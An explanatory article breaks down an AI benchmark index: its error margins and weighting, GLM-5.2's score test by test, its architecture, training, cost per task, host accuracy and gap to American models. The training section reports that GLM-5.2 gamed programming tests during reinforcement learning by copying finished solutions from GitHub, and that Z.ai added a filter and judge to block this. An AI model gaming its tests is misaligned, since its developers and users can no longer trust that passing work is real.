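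The tests also cover only part of the work they represent. In GDPval-AA, a model receives complete instructions and delivers its files once, whereas an employee would often have to find out what the client wants and revise a draft. The tasks come from occupations that matter to the US economy and leave out manual work.

### The margin of error

The index has a margin of error of plus or minus one point, which is too large to rank the three leading models of mid-April 2026. Blockchain.News' *GDPval-AA Benchmark Criticized* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.3 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2 and GPT-5.4 at 56.8.

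GDPval-AA contributes little to this kind of error. In November, the leading models' ratings on version 2.1 of the test had margins of error of 18 to 27 Elo points, or 0.2 to 0.3 index points under the index's version 4.1 formula. In Terminal-Bench, three runs of 89 tasks make 267 attempts, and a model would have to succeed in about 17 more of them to gain one index point.

These margines describe how much a model's score might vary if it took the same tests again. A different selection of tasks could change the score by more. If the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks were a random sample of all command-line work, the result of a model that solves half of them would be uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, or 1.7 points on the index. Much of this error would affect all models alike, because a harder selection would lower all their scores, so it matters less for the gap between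 two models than for their individual scores.

### Objections to a single score

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, criticized GDPval-AA v2 on the day version 4.1 came out. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected that AI models were judging other AI models on public questions, and that it was unclear how Artificial Analysis had established the human baseline. In April, he had already criticized the earlier edition, in which Gemini was the only judge.

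Using a panel of three judges addresses part of this criticism, because no single model's biases now decide the ratings. The judges may still share biases, for instance toward attractive formatting. According to systems-analysis.ru, human experts did the grading in OpenAI's original study of these tasks, and part of Claude Opus 4.1's lead came from its polished documents. OpenAI also tried an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts in 66% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 71%. This suggests AI judges can come fairly close to human ones, although OpenAI's grader was not the panel that Artificial Analysis uses.

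The human baseline looks doubtful if one takes the ratings literally. Claude Opus 4.8 leads the human experts by 638 points, which under the Elo formula means judges should prefer its files about 97% of the time. In OpenAI's 2025 study, the best model matched or beat the experts on just under half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, but Opus 4.8's rating of 1638 is weak evidence that experts now lose almost every time.

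The baseline, however, hardly affects the ranking. If Artificial Analysis had set the human experts at 1100 instead of 1000, every model's rating would have risen by 100 points and its index score by one point, leaving the distances between models the same. The width of the scale has more influence, since dividing by 1000 instead of 2000 would have doubled how much every lead on GDPval-AA adds to the index score.

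More generally, any set of weights is a matter of judgment. On version 4.1, a model can gain two index points either by lowering its hallucination rate by 50 percentage points or by raising its Elo score in office work by 200 points, and the index score does not show which improvement it made. A law firm may care much more about the first, while a company that wants to automate its presentations may care much more about the second.

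The June rescoring widened GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from three points to nine and swapped the ranks of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, although the models had not changed. A gap of several points can therefore reflect the choice of tests as well as the models' ability.

A plain average also counts a gain of ten percentage points the same wherever it occurs on a test. Going from 5% to 15% on CritPt may require a much better model than going from 80% to 90% on GPQA Diamond, but both add 0.6 points to the index. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite that accounts for how difficult each test is and how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. Its results are harder for readers to check because they come from a statistical model rather than simple addition.

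Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not fit every use, but calls it a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". That is the company's opinion of its own product, but the index has two practical advantages. The company runs all the tests itself under the same conditions, and it publishes the component scores and weights, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. It also offers indexes for single fields, including law, health care and finance, each with its own abilities and weights.

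## How GLM-5.2 reached 51, test by test

GLM-5.2 got 26.5 of its 51 points from the three agentic tests and 24.5 from the six tests of questions and programming problems. The agentic tests account for about two thirds of its eleven-point gain over GLM-5.1, a model of the same size. Z.ai made two major changes to the architecture, but both mainly save computation, so the higher score probably came from training and longer reasoning.

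### The calculation

Artificial Analysis published GLM-5.2's result on each test along with the total, so readers can redo the calculation. Only the result on GDPval-AA v2, the test of office work, needs converting, because it is an Elo rating. The formula given earlier converts GLM-5.2's rating of 1524 to a score of 51.2. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* confirms that the firm used this formula for version 4.1.

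The table multiplies each score by its weight.

| Component | GLM-5.2's score | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78 | 16% | 12.48 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 51.2 | 20% | 10.24 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89 | 6% | 5.34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40 | 12% | 4.80 |
| AA-LCR | 71 | 6% | 4.26 |
| SciCode | 50 | 8% | 4.00 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 27 | 14% | 3.78 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 71.9 | 4% | 2.88 |
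| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 25.1 | 8% | 2.01 |
| CritPt | 21 | 6% | 1.26 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **51.0** |

Artificial Analysis rounded seven of the ten scores to whole numbers. Even if every rounding went in the same direction, the total would change by only 0.34 points, and the result would still be 51.

Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, contributed the most points, although GDPval-AA has a larger weight. GLM-5.2 lost the most points, 10.2, on τ³-Bench Banking, where it handled only 27% of a bank's support cases correctly. GPQA Diamond and CritPt are science tests with the same weight. GLM-5.2 answered 89% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, which contributed 5.3 points, and 21% on CritPt, which contributed 1.3.

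Z.ai's own Terminal-Bench results are somewhat higher than the 78 that Artificial Analysis measured. A Hugging Face page lists 81.0 with Terminus-2, the program Artificial Analysis also uses to connect models to the command line, and 82.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. The difference between 78 and 81 is about eight of the 267 attempts that Artificial Analysis scored, or half an index point, and could be due to chance.

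### The gain over GLM-5.1

Artificial Analysis' announcement gives GLM-5.2's improvement over GLM-5.1 on every component except GDPval-AA v2. The nine published improvements account for 8.5 of the eleven index points, which leaves about 2.5 for GDPval-AA. That corresponds to roughly 250 Elo points and would put GLM-5.1's rating near 1270. Because of rounding, GDPval-AA's contribution could be about a point higher or lower.

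| Component | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62 | 78 | 2.56 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | about 1270 (estimate) | 1524 | about 2.5 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 12 | 27 | 2.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 40 | 1.44 |
| CritPt | 5 | 21 | 0.96 |
| SciCode | 43 | 50 | 0.56 |
| AA-LCR | 62 | 71 | 0.54 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86 | 89 | 0.18 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 24.2 | 25.1 | 0.07 |
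| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 70.6 | 71.9 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | | **11** |

Gains on the three agentic tests added about 7.2 points to the index, while gains on CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond added 2.6. Terminal-Bench and τ³-Bench alone added 4.7, so the agentic tests contributed more than the science tests even without the estimate for GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis wrote that GLM-5.2 had improved "particularly" in scientific reasoning, and put CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam first in its list of gains. GLM-5.2 solved about 15 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt, up from about 4 for GLM-5.1, but the test has a weight of only 6%, so the extra solutions added less than one point to the index.

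The weights in version 4.1 favor agentic tests, but they explain only part of GLM-5.2's gain over GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 improved by an average of about 14 points on the agentic half of the index and about 8 on the other half. With equal weights for all ten components, the gain would still be about nine points.

Contamination cannot easily explain the gain on CritPt, whose solutions are private, but outsiders cannot rule it out for the gains on the public tests.

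### IndexShare

GLM-5.2 kept most of GLM-5.1's design. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, a program for running language models, lists two major changes to the architecture in *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026). One is IndexShare, which reduces the computation that long texts require, and the other is an improved method of predicting several tokens at once.

Each of the model's 78 layers has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. In ordinary attention, a layer uses all the earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Since GLM-5, Z.ai has instead used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from the company DeepSeek. A small component called an indexer scores every earlier token for relevance, and the layer then applies its main attention step only to the 2,048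 highest-scoring tokens.

*LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training models with very long texts, gives the indexer's formula. The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

I(t, s) = Σ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s)), summed over j = 1 to 32.

The indexer has 32 parallel parts, called heads. Each head j compares a query q, calculated from the current token, with a key k, calculated from the earlier token. Both are lists of 128 numbers. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the weights w determine how much each head counts.

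The main attention step handles at most 2,048 tokens, so the computation it needs stops growing once the text is longer than that. The indexer, however, still scores every earlier token. On a million-token text, the 78 indexers of the older design would do most of the model's computation.

Much of that work is redundant, because neighboring layers tend to select the same tokens. *IndexCache* (2026), which describes the method Z.ai adapted, proposes that some layers run an indexer and the layers after them reuse its selection. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the study found that adjacent layers' selections overlapped by 70% to 100%.

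In GLM-5.2, one layer usually runs an indexer to select a list of tokens, and the next three layers reuse that list. Those three layers still compute their own attention over the listed tokens, so they can draw different information from them. The first few layers don't follow this pattern. In total, *LongStraw* counts 21 layers that run an indexer and 57 that reuse a list.

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, IndexShare reduces computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the context is a million tokens long. A rough calculation gives the same figure. An indexer has 32 heads of 128 numbers each, and each number takes one multiplication and one addition, so scoring one earlier token takes about 8,192 operations. At GLM-5.2's full context of 1,048,576 tokens, one indexer needs about 8.6 billion operations for each new token. IndexShare cuts the number of indexers from 78 to 21,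 which reduces their combined operations from about 670 billion to 180 billion. The model's 40 billion active parameters add about 80 billion operations in both cases, so the total falls from about 750 billion to 260 billion, a factor of 2.9. This leaves out the main attention step, which needs far less computation than the indexers at this length.

IndexShare saves much less on short texts. By the same calculation, the saving is a factor of about 1.5 at 100,000 tokens, about the length of the material in an AA-LCR question, and only about 5% at 10,000 tokens. Most questions in the index are much shorter than that, so IndexShare saves little on them.

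Cutting computation by a factor of 2.9 speeds the model up by less than that. Raschka points out that moving data and storing information about earlier tokens also take time and memory, and that IndexShare does not reduce memory use in the same proportion. In the *IndexCache* study, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters that kept a quarter of its indexers read its input up to 1.82 times as fast and generated text up to 1.48 times as fast with 200,000 tokens of context.

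IndexShare is unlikely to have raised GLM-5.2's score directly. A layer that reuses another layer's selection can miss tokens that its own indexer would have found. On GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, *LatentIndex* (2026) tested an alternative in which the layers share part of the indexer's data but each makes its own selection. This captured more of the relevant tokens than plain reuse did, especially in long texts. But those tests involved no retraining, whereas Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with IndexShare, so the remaining indexers could adapt. The loss in GLM-5.2 may therefore be very small.

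Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 beat GLM-5.1 on long-context tests with less computation, and GLM-5.2's nine-point gain on AA-LCR fits that claim. But Z.ai also gave GLM-5.2 much more training on long texts, so these results do not measure the effect of IndexShare alone. IndexShare may have helped indirectly, by making it practical to train and run the model on long tasks.

### Multi-token prediction

The second architectural change makes GLM-5.2 generate text faster. A language model normally runs through all its layers once for every token it writes. GLM-5.2 has a small extra layer that drafts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects. This method is called speculative decoding, and it saves more time when the main model accepts longer drafts.

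Z.ai raised the average number of accepted tokens by 20%, from 4.56 to 5.47. It tested the changes in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to measure their effect. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai first let the later drafting steps reuse the token selection and stored data from the first step, which raised the average to 5.10. The rest of the gain came from a new rule for accepting tokens, called rejection sampling, and a new training objective for the drafting layer. Each step built on the one before, so, as Raschka notes, the experiment does not isolate the effect of IndexShare.

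Longer accepted drafts should not affect the index score. With rejection sampling, the final text follows the same probabilities as if the main model had written every token itself, so a poor draft slows generation but does not make the answer worse.

The benefit is speed. LMSYS reports that SGLang reached more than 500 tokens per second on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, handling one request at a time. That figure also reflects two weeks of other improvements to the software. Most users share a server with many others, so they will probably get lower speeds.

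### Training on long tasks

Z.ai's training changes are more likely to have raised the score. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.2: Built for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the company greatly expanded training with contexts of up to a million tokens, covering large programming projects, automated research, performance optimization and difficult debugging. These tasks resemble those in Terminal-Bench and the longer GDPval-AA tasks, which require a model to keep track of its files and earlier decisions.

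Part of this training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. In this method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets credit based on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of four attempts succeed, the average is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above average and each failure is 0.5 below.

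This became impractical for GLM-5.2, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains. The tasks ran so long that Z.ai divided the attempts into pieces, which were hard to compare with a group average. The company switched to Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method in which a second model, the critic, estimates how well an attempt is likely to go. If the critic gives an attempt a 30% chance and it succeeds, the result is 0.7 better than expected. Z.ai can therefore judge each attempt without comparing it to others.

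Long tasks also gave the model more opportunities to cheat. An automatic test usually decides whether an attempt at a programming task has succeeded, so a model with web access may pass by finding a finished solution on GitHub instead of writing one. GLM-5.2 took such shortcuts more often during training than GLM-5.1 did. Training would otherwise have rewarded them, so Z.ai added a filter that flagged suspicious tool calls, and had another language model judge whether each flagged call was a shortcut. If it was, the system blocked the call and returned dummy data so that the attempt could continue.

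Z.ai runs its reinforcement learning on slime, a software framework it developed. Slime is asynchronous, meaning that some chips can generate new attempts while others update the model. In a simpler system, one very long attempt could leave many chips idle. Slime lets a company do more training with the same hardware, which can lead to a better model. But *GLM-5* describes slime as already part of the GLM-5 model's training, so the framework alone cannot explain why GLM-5.2 scored higher than GLM-5.1.

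### What probably raised the score

No published ablation measures how any of these changes affected GLM-5.2's test scores. The multi-token prediction ablation measures accepted tokens, and the speed measurements in *IndexCache* come from a different model. To find out how much the long-task training contributed, Z.ai would have to train a version of GLM-5.2 without it and run both versions on the same tests.

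GLM-5.2 improved greatly on Terminal-Bench, as one would expect after extra training on programming tasks, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by less than one percentage point. Models learn most of their factual knowledge during the first and longest stage of training, so these results fit the view that Z.ai mainly improved how the model works through problems rather than how much it knows.

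The gains on CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam are harder to connect to the changes Z.ai described, because neither test involves long programming projects. Longer reasoning may partly explain them, since GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 output tokens per task in the index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Z.ai says that GLM-5.2 also did much better than GLM-5.1 at similar token budgets, but its comparison covers only agentic programming, so the effect of longer reasoning on the science questions remains unknown.

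## The seven-point margin over open rivals and what it cost to run

GLM-5.2 gained most of its lead over the other leading open-weight models on the agentic tests, but at least one of them beat it on four of the index's ten components. It also cost more per task than any of them, from one and a half times as much as Kimi K2.6 to about nine times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The models behind GLM-5.2

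The table lists the closest open-weight models on version 4.1 of the index and the two best American ones. All scores date from 16 June 2026 except those of the American models, which date from mid-July.

| Model | Maker | Total / active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (max) | Z.ai | 744 billion / 40 billion | 51 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 428 billion / 23 billion | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 44 |
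| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion / 42 billion | 42 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines (US) | 975 billion / 41 billion | 41 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 550 billion / 55 billion | 38 |

GLM-5.2 leads even though four of the six models below it have more total parameters and four use more parameters per token.

Inkling replaced Nemotron 3 Ultra as the best American open-weight model on 15 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). It was Thinking Machines' first full language model release, and it accepts images and audio as well as text. Inkling did better than Kimi K2.6 on office work and banking support but scored two points lower overall. The other well-known American open-weight models scored much lower, with Google's Gemma 4 31B at 29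 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 24.

### Where the seven points came from

Version 4.1 did not change the tests it kept from version 4.0, so the rivals' earlier results on them still apply. The MiniMax-M3 results come from Artificial Analysis, and most of the DeepSeek V4 Pro results come from *AI Benchmark Model*, a website that reproduces Artificial Analysis's data. The last two columns show each difference in score multiplied by the component's weight.

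| Component | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Points ahead of M3 | Points ahead of V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1524 | 1418 | 1328 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40 | 37 | 36 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| SciCode | 50 | 45 | 50 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89 | 93 | 89 | −0.2 | 0 |
| AA-LCR | 71 | 74 | 66 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| CritPt | 21 | 4 | 4 to 12 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
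| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 25 | 15 | about 43 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 72 | 84 | 6 | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Bench Banking | 78 and 27 | – | – | about 4.2 | about 2.3 |
| **Total** | | | | **7** | **7** |

The figures for Terminal-Bench and τ³-Bench come from subtracting the other components from the seven-point margin. They could be off by half a point or slightly more because the totals are rounded.

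The three agentic tests account for about 5.3 points of GLM-5.2's seven-point lead over MiniMax-M3. MiniMax reported that M3 scored 66% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If Artificial Analysis measured about the same, M3 handled about 10% of the banking cases correctly, compared with 27% for GLM-5.2. CritPt added another point to the lead, since M3 solved only about three of the 70 physics problems.

M3 was better at graduate-level science questions, at reasoning over long documents and at declining questions it could not answer correctly. Together, these results reduced GLM-5.2's lead by about 0.9 points. If all ten components had equal weight and M3's two missing scores were 66% and 10%, the lead would be about five points. Version 4.1's emphasis on agentic tasks therefore explains only part of the lead.

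The agentic tests account for about 4.3 points of GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the rest comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives V4 Pro a hallucination rate of 94% and a score of −10 on its Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that V4 Pro answered about 43% of the questions correctly. GLM-5.2 answered 25% correctly but declined far more often when it did not have the right answer. The difference in accuracy reduced GLM-5.2's lead by 1.5 points, and the difference in hallucination increased it by 2.6.

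Kimi K2.6 was eight points behind GLM-5.2. Its July rating of 1190 on GDPval-AA v2 accounts for about 3.3 points of the gap, and its 21% on the banking test accounts for another 0.8. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was higher than GLM-5.2's, at 33%, but so was its hallucination rate, at 39% against 28%. Kimi K2.6 led GLM-5.2 by 0.2 index points on those two components combined.

Factual knowledge was GLM-5.2's clearest weakness relative to other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling (40%) all answered more questions correctly, and only M3 did worse among the models with published figures here. This weakness matters less when the model can look facts up, as it can in the office tasks.

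### Tokens and cost per task

GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 output tokens per task on average, compared with 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35,000 for Kimi K2.6, 26,000 for GLM-5.1 and 24,000 for MiniMax-M3. Longer output alone does not explain its lead, since V4 Pro generated almost as much and scored seven points lower.

The average task cost $0.46 with GLM-5.2. Output accounted for about $0.19 of that, at Z.ai's price of $4.40 per million output tokens. The other $0.27 was for input, which accumulates quickly in agentic tasks.

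GLM-5.1 had the same prices per token but cost only $0.25 per task. By the same calculation, GLM-5.2's output cost $0.08 more per task and its input about $0.13 more. Longer reasoning therefore explains only part of the increase. GLM-5.2 also processed more input, or less of its input was repeated text billed at the discounted rate.

In its announcement of version 4.1, Artificial Analysis describes cost per task as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. Running all of the roughly 9,200 tasks on GLM-5.2 cost $867.88, which works out to about $0.09 per task, not the reported $0.46. GLM-5.2's model page calls the figure a weighted average, which fits the numbers better. The weights are probably those of the index. If so, the three agentic tests have half the weight, although they supply only 406 of the tasks, and the 6,000 short factual questions of AA-Omniscience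 have 12%. The $0.46 would then be closer to the cost of an agentic task than to the cost of answering a question.

### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro was so much cheaper

DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $0.05 per task, or $0.04 according to another announcement on the same day. It cost so little mostly because DeepSeek's prices were low. Multiplying output tokens by active parameters gives a rough measure of the computation needed to write an answer. By this measure, V4 Pro needed about 5% more computation per task than GLM-5.2, but its users paid about a ninth as much.

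DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more expensive at its launch in April, when it cost $1,071 to run through version 4.0 of the index, more than Kimi K2.6 ($948) and about twice as much as GLM-5.1 ($544). A month later it cost $268, a quarter as much, according to survival8 (2026), a blog that credits Artificial Analysis and the South China Morning Post. At the April price of $3.48 per million output tokens, the 37,000 tokens per task on version 4.1 would have cost $0.13, well above the total per task that Artificial Analysis published in June.

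Discounts on repeated input also lower the cost. A host can store its calculations for text that a model has already processed and charge less when the same text appears again, which counts as a cache hit. Z.ai takes 81% off the input price for cache hits. On 31 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put DeepSeek's discount at about 98%, compared with 90% at most of the industry, and named it as a main reason that a smaller DeepSeek model costs so little per task.

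MiniMax-M3 cost $0.18 per task, with both low prices and short answers. Its output cost about $0.03 per task, less than a sixth of what GLM-5.2's output cost.

### The Pareto frontier of score and cost

Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5.2 was on the Pareto frontier of score and cost per task. A model is on this frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money. The table applies this test to eight models, using the costs published on 16 June.

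| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cheaper model with at least the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.78 | none |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 | none |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | $0.46 | none |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | $0.18 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | $0.05 | none |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | $0.31 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax-M3 |
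| GLM-5.1 | 40 | $0.25 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax-M3 |

MiniMax-M3 cost less than half as much as GLM-5.2 but was not on the frontier, because DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same rounded score and cost even less. GLM-5.2 was on the frontier because every model that scored higher also cost more. Models on the frontier are not necessarily cheap. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the table, was on it because no other model scored as high.

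This is why Artificial Analysis could also call GLM-5.2 "particularly expensive" for an open-weight model of its size. It was comparing GLM-5.2 with other large open-weight models, which averaged $0.42 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. GLM-5.2 cost more than three times as much for each. The cheaper models scored lower, so GLM-5.2 stayed on the frontier.

GLM-5.2 scored seven index points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro and cost $0.41 more per task, or about $0.06 per extra point. GPT-5.5 scored another four points higher, at about $0.13 per point, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above GPT-5.5 for an extra $0.79 per task. Whether seven points are worth paying nine times as much depends on the work. A failed programming task can easily cost a company more than $0.41 in employee time, but the cheaper model may be good enough for sorting a million emails.

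GLM-5.2 was not especially quick either. At the 112 tokens per second Artificial Analysis measured in June, it would take about 6.4 minutes to write the output for an average task. Claude Opus 4.8 also took 6.4 minutes, while GPT-5.5 took 3.7 minutes and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 1.6 minutes.

### Why the published cost changed

On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GLM-5.2's cost per task at $0.32. That month, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article in The Batch, put it at $0.47. Neither source explained why its figure differed from June's $0.46.

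The most likely reason is a change in the measured rate of cache hits. Artificial Analysis now calculates costs from live measurements of how often a model's input comes from the cache, rather than from the rate during the original test. The firm describes this method for a later version of the index, but may already have used it in July.

Caching alone could plausibly change the cost of running GLM-5.2 substantially. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens for new input and $0.26 for cached input. Suppose the model read 410,000 input tokens on an average task. If 65% of them came from the cache, the input would cost $0.27 and the whole task $0.46. If 95% did, the same input would cost $0.13 and the whole task, with the same output, $0.32.

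Other models' costs also changed. The cost per task of Claude Fable 5 fell from $3.25 in June to $2.75 in The Batch's article, while that of Claude Opus 4.8 rose by two cents. Cost per task is therefore less stable than the index score, and comparisons are safest when all the figures come from the same day. At $0.32, GLM-5.2 would still have cost several times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The same weights on different hosts

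The companies that host GLM-5.2 don't all deliver the same quality. Some compress the weights to save memory, some write their own software to increase speed, and some set the model up incorrectly. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) described the same problem earlier for gpt-oss-120b, whose results on a mathematics test varied from host to host.

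On 4 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure these differences. An endpoint is the connection through which a host offers a model. The firm ran the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's instructions, and compared each endpoint with this reference on 500 tasks that require correct calls to software tools, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 25 from AA-LCR.

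Each result is a percentage of the reference result, and the three percentages count equally. An endpoint that matches the reference on tool calls and long documents but gets only half as many exam questions right scores (100 + 100 + 50) / 3, or about 83%. Artificial Analysis repeats every test at least three times and calculates a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes 100%, the endpoint counts as equal to the reference, because a score of, say, 98% may fall short only by chance.

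For GLM-5.2, the main problem was the limit on output length. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it never gives an answer. On the exam questions, the most restrictive endpoints scored at most half as high as the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists compression and limits on reasoning effort as other possible causes of low scores on this test. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores varied less between endpoints, and most matched the reference.

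*GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, Artificial Analysis' Chinese-language comparison of GLM-5.2 hosts from the autumn of 2026, lists percentages for 11 of 17 endpoints. These appear to be Endpoint Accuracy scores. Eight are between 97% and 100%, including those of FriendliAI, Nebius and Fireworks. One of Baseten's two endpoints is listed at 93%, Scaleway's at 75% and DeepInfra's at 73%. Z.ai's own endpoint has no percentage.

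If these are accuracy scores, neither price nor compression predicts them well. In November, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed DeepInfra as the second-cheapest host, at $0.37 per million tokens for a typical mix of input and output, and Scaleway as the most expensive, at $2.52. DeepInfra and Nebius both used versions of the model with four bits per parameter, a quarter as many as the full-size download, but Nebius had 100%.

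GLM-5.2's score of 51 assumes max effort and the longest answers that Z.ai permits, so a user whose host sets lower limits may get a weaker model. If those limits cut GLM-5.2's result on Humanity's Last Exam from 40% to 20%, that alone would take 2.4 points off its index score. The loss on the full exam would probably be smaller, because the 250 questions in the accuracy test are harder than average. For the same reason, an endpoint with 73% accuracy would not necessarily score 73% of 51. Before choosing a host, a user can check its limits on answer length and context, and compare its accuracy score with those of other hosts.

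## The distance to the leading American proprietary models

When Artificial Analysis added GLM-5.2 to the index, the model was four points behind GPT-5.5, five behind Claude Opus 4.8 and nine behind Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5 at office work but did worse on command-line tasks, science questions and programming problems. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's best model doubled to eight points.

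### Scores and ranks

The table shows scores on version 4.1. Those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash come from July announcements, the others from June.

| Model | Maker | Score | Distance from GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) | Anthropic | 60 | +9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max), released 9 July | OpenAI | 59 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | Anthropic | 56 | +5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 55 | +4 |
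| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 53.5 | +2.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | Z.ai | 51 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 50 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 46 | −5 |

The gap was much wider before GLM-5.2. The best earlier open-weight models scored 44, 12 points behind Opus 4.8 and 16 behind Fable 5 on the same version of the index.

GLM-5.2 ranked third, fourth or fifth overall, depending on which models one counts. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranked it third, counting only the models then available. Adding Fable 5 makes it fourth, and adding Opus 4.7 as well, an older model whose score appears in ai-updates.pages.dev's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), makes it fifth.

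GLM-5.2 may rank lower still on a leaderboard that lists every effort setting separately. On version 4.0, GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored the same as Opus 4.7 at max, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). If that also held on version 4.1, the medium, high and xhigh settings of GPT-5.5 would each take a place above GLM-5.2.

Z.ai was the third company with a model at 51 or above, after Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had none. Its Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50, as did the successor released on 21 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). GLM-5.2's one-point lead over them is within the index's margin of error, but it trails Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by more than that margin.

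GLM-5.2's rank fell quickly in July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists four new models with higher scores: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (57), GPT-5.6 Terra (55) and Grok 4.5 (54), from the American company SpaceXAI. Counting the older models that already scored higher, GLM-5.2 was ninth at best by 17 July. Two more American models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, matched its score of 51. Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, also cost less per task than GLM-5.2.

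### Why Fable 5 was unavailable

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and it immediately ranked first on the index. Within a week, the US banned foreign users from the model and Anthropic suspended it. The Batch dates both events to the day before GLM-5.2's release, which would be 12 June if that refers to the release to subscribers or 15 June if it refers to the publication of the weights. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5 first but called it "currently unavailable".

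Access returned around the beginning of July. On 8 July, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) described Anthropic's relaunch of the model as only days old. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best alternative available to customers therefore grew from five points in the second half of June to nine in mid-July, although no score had changed.

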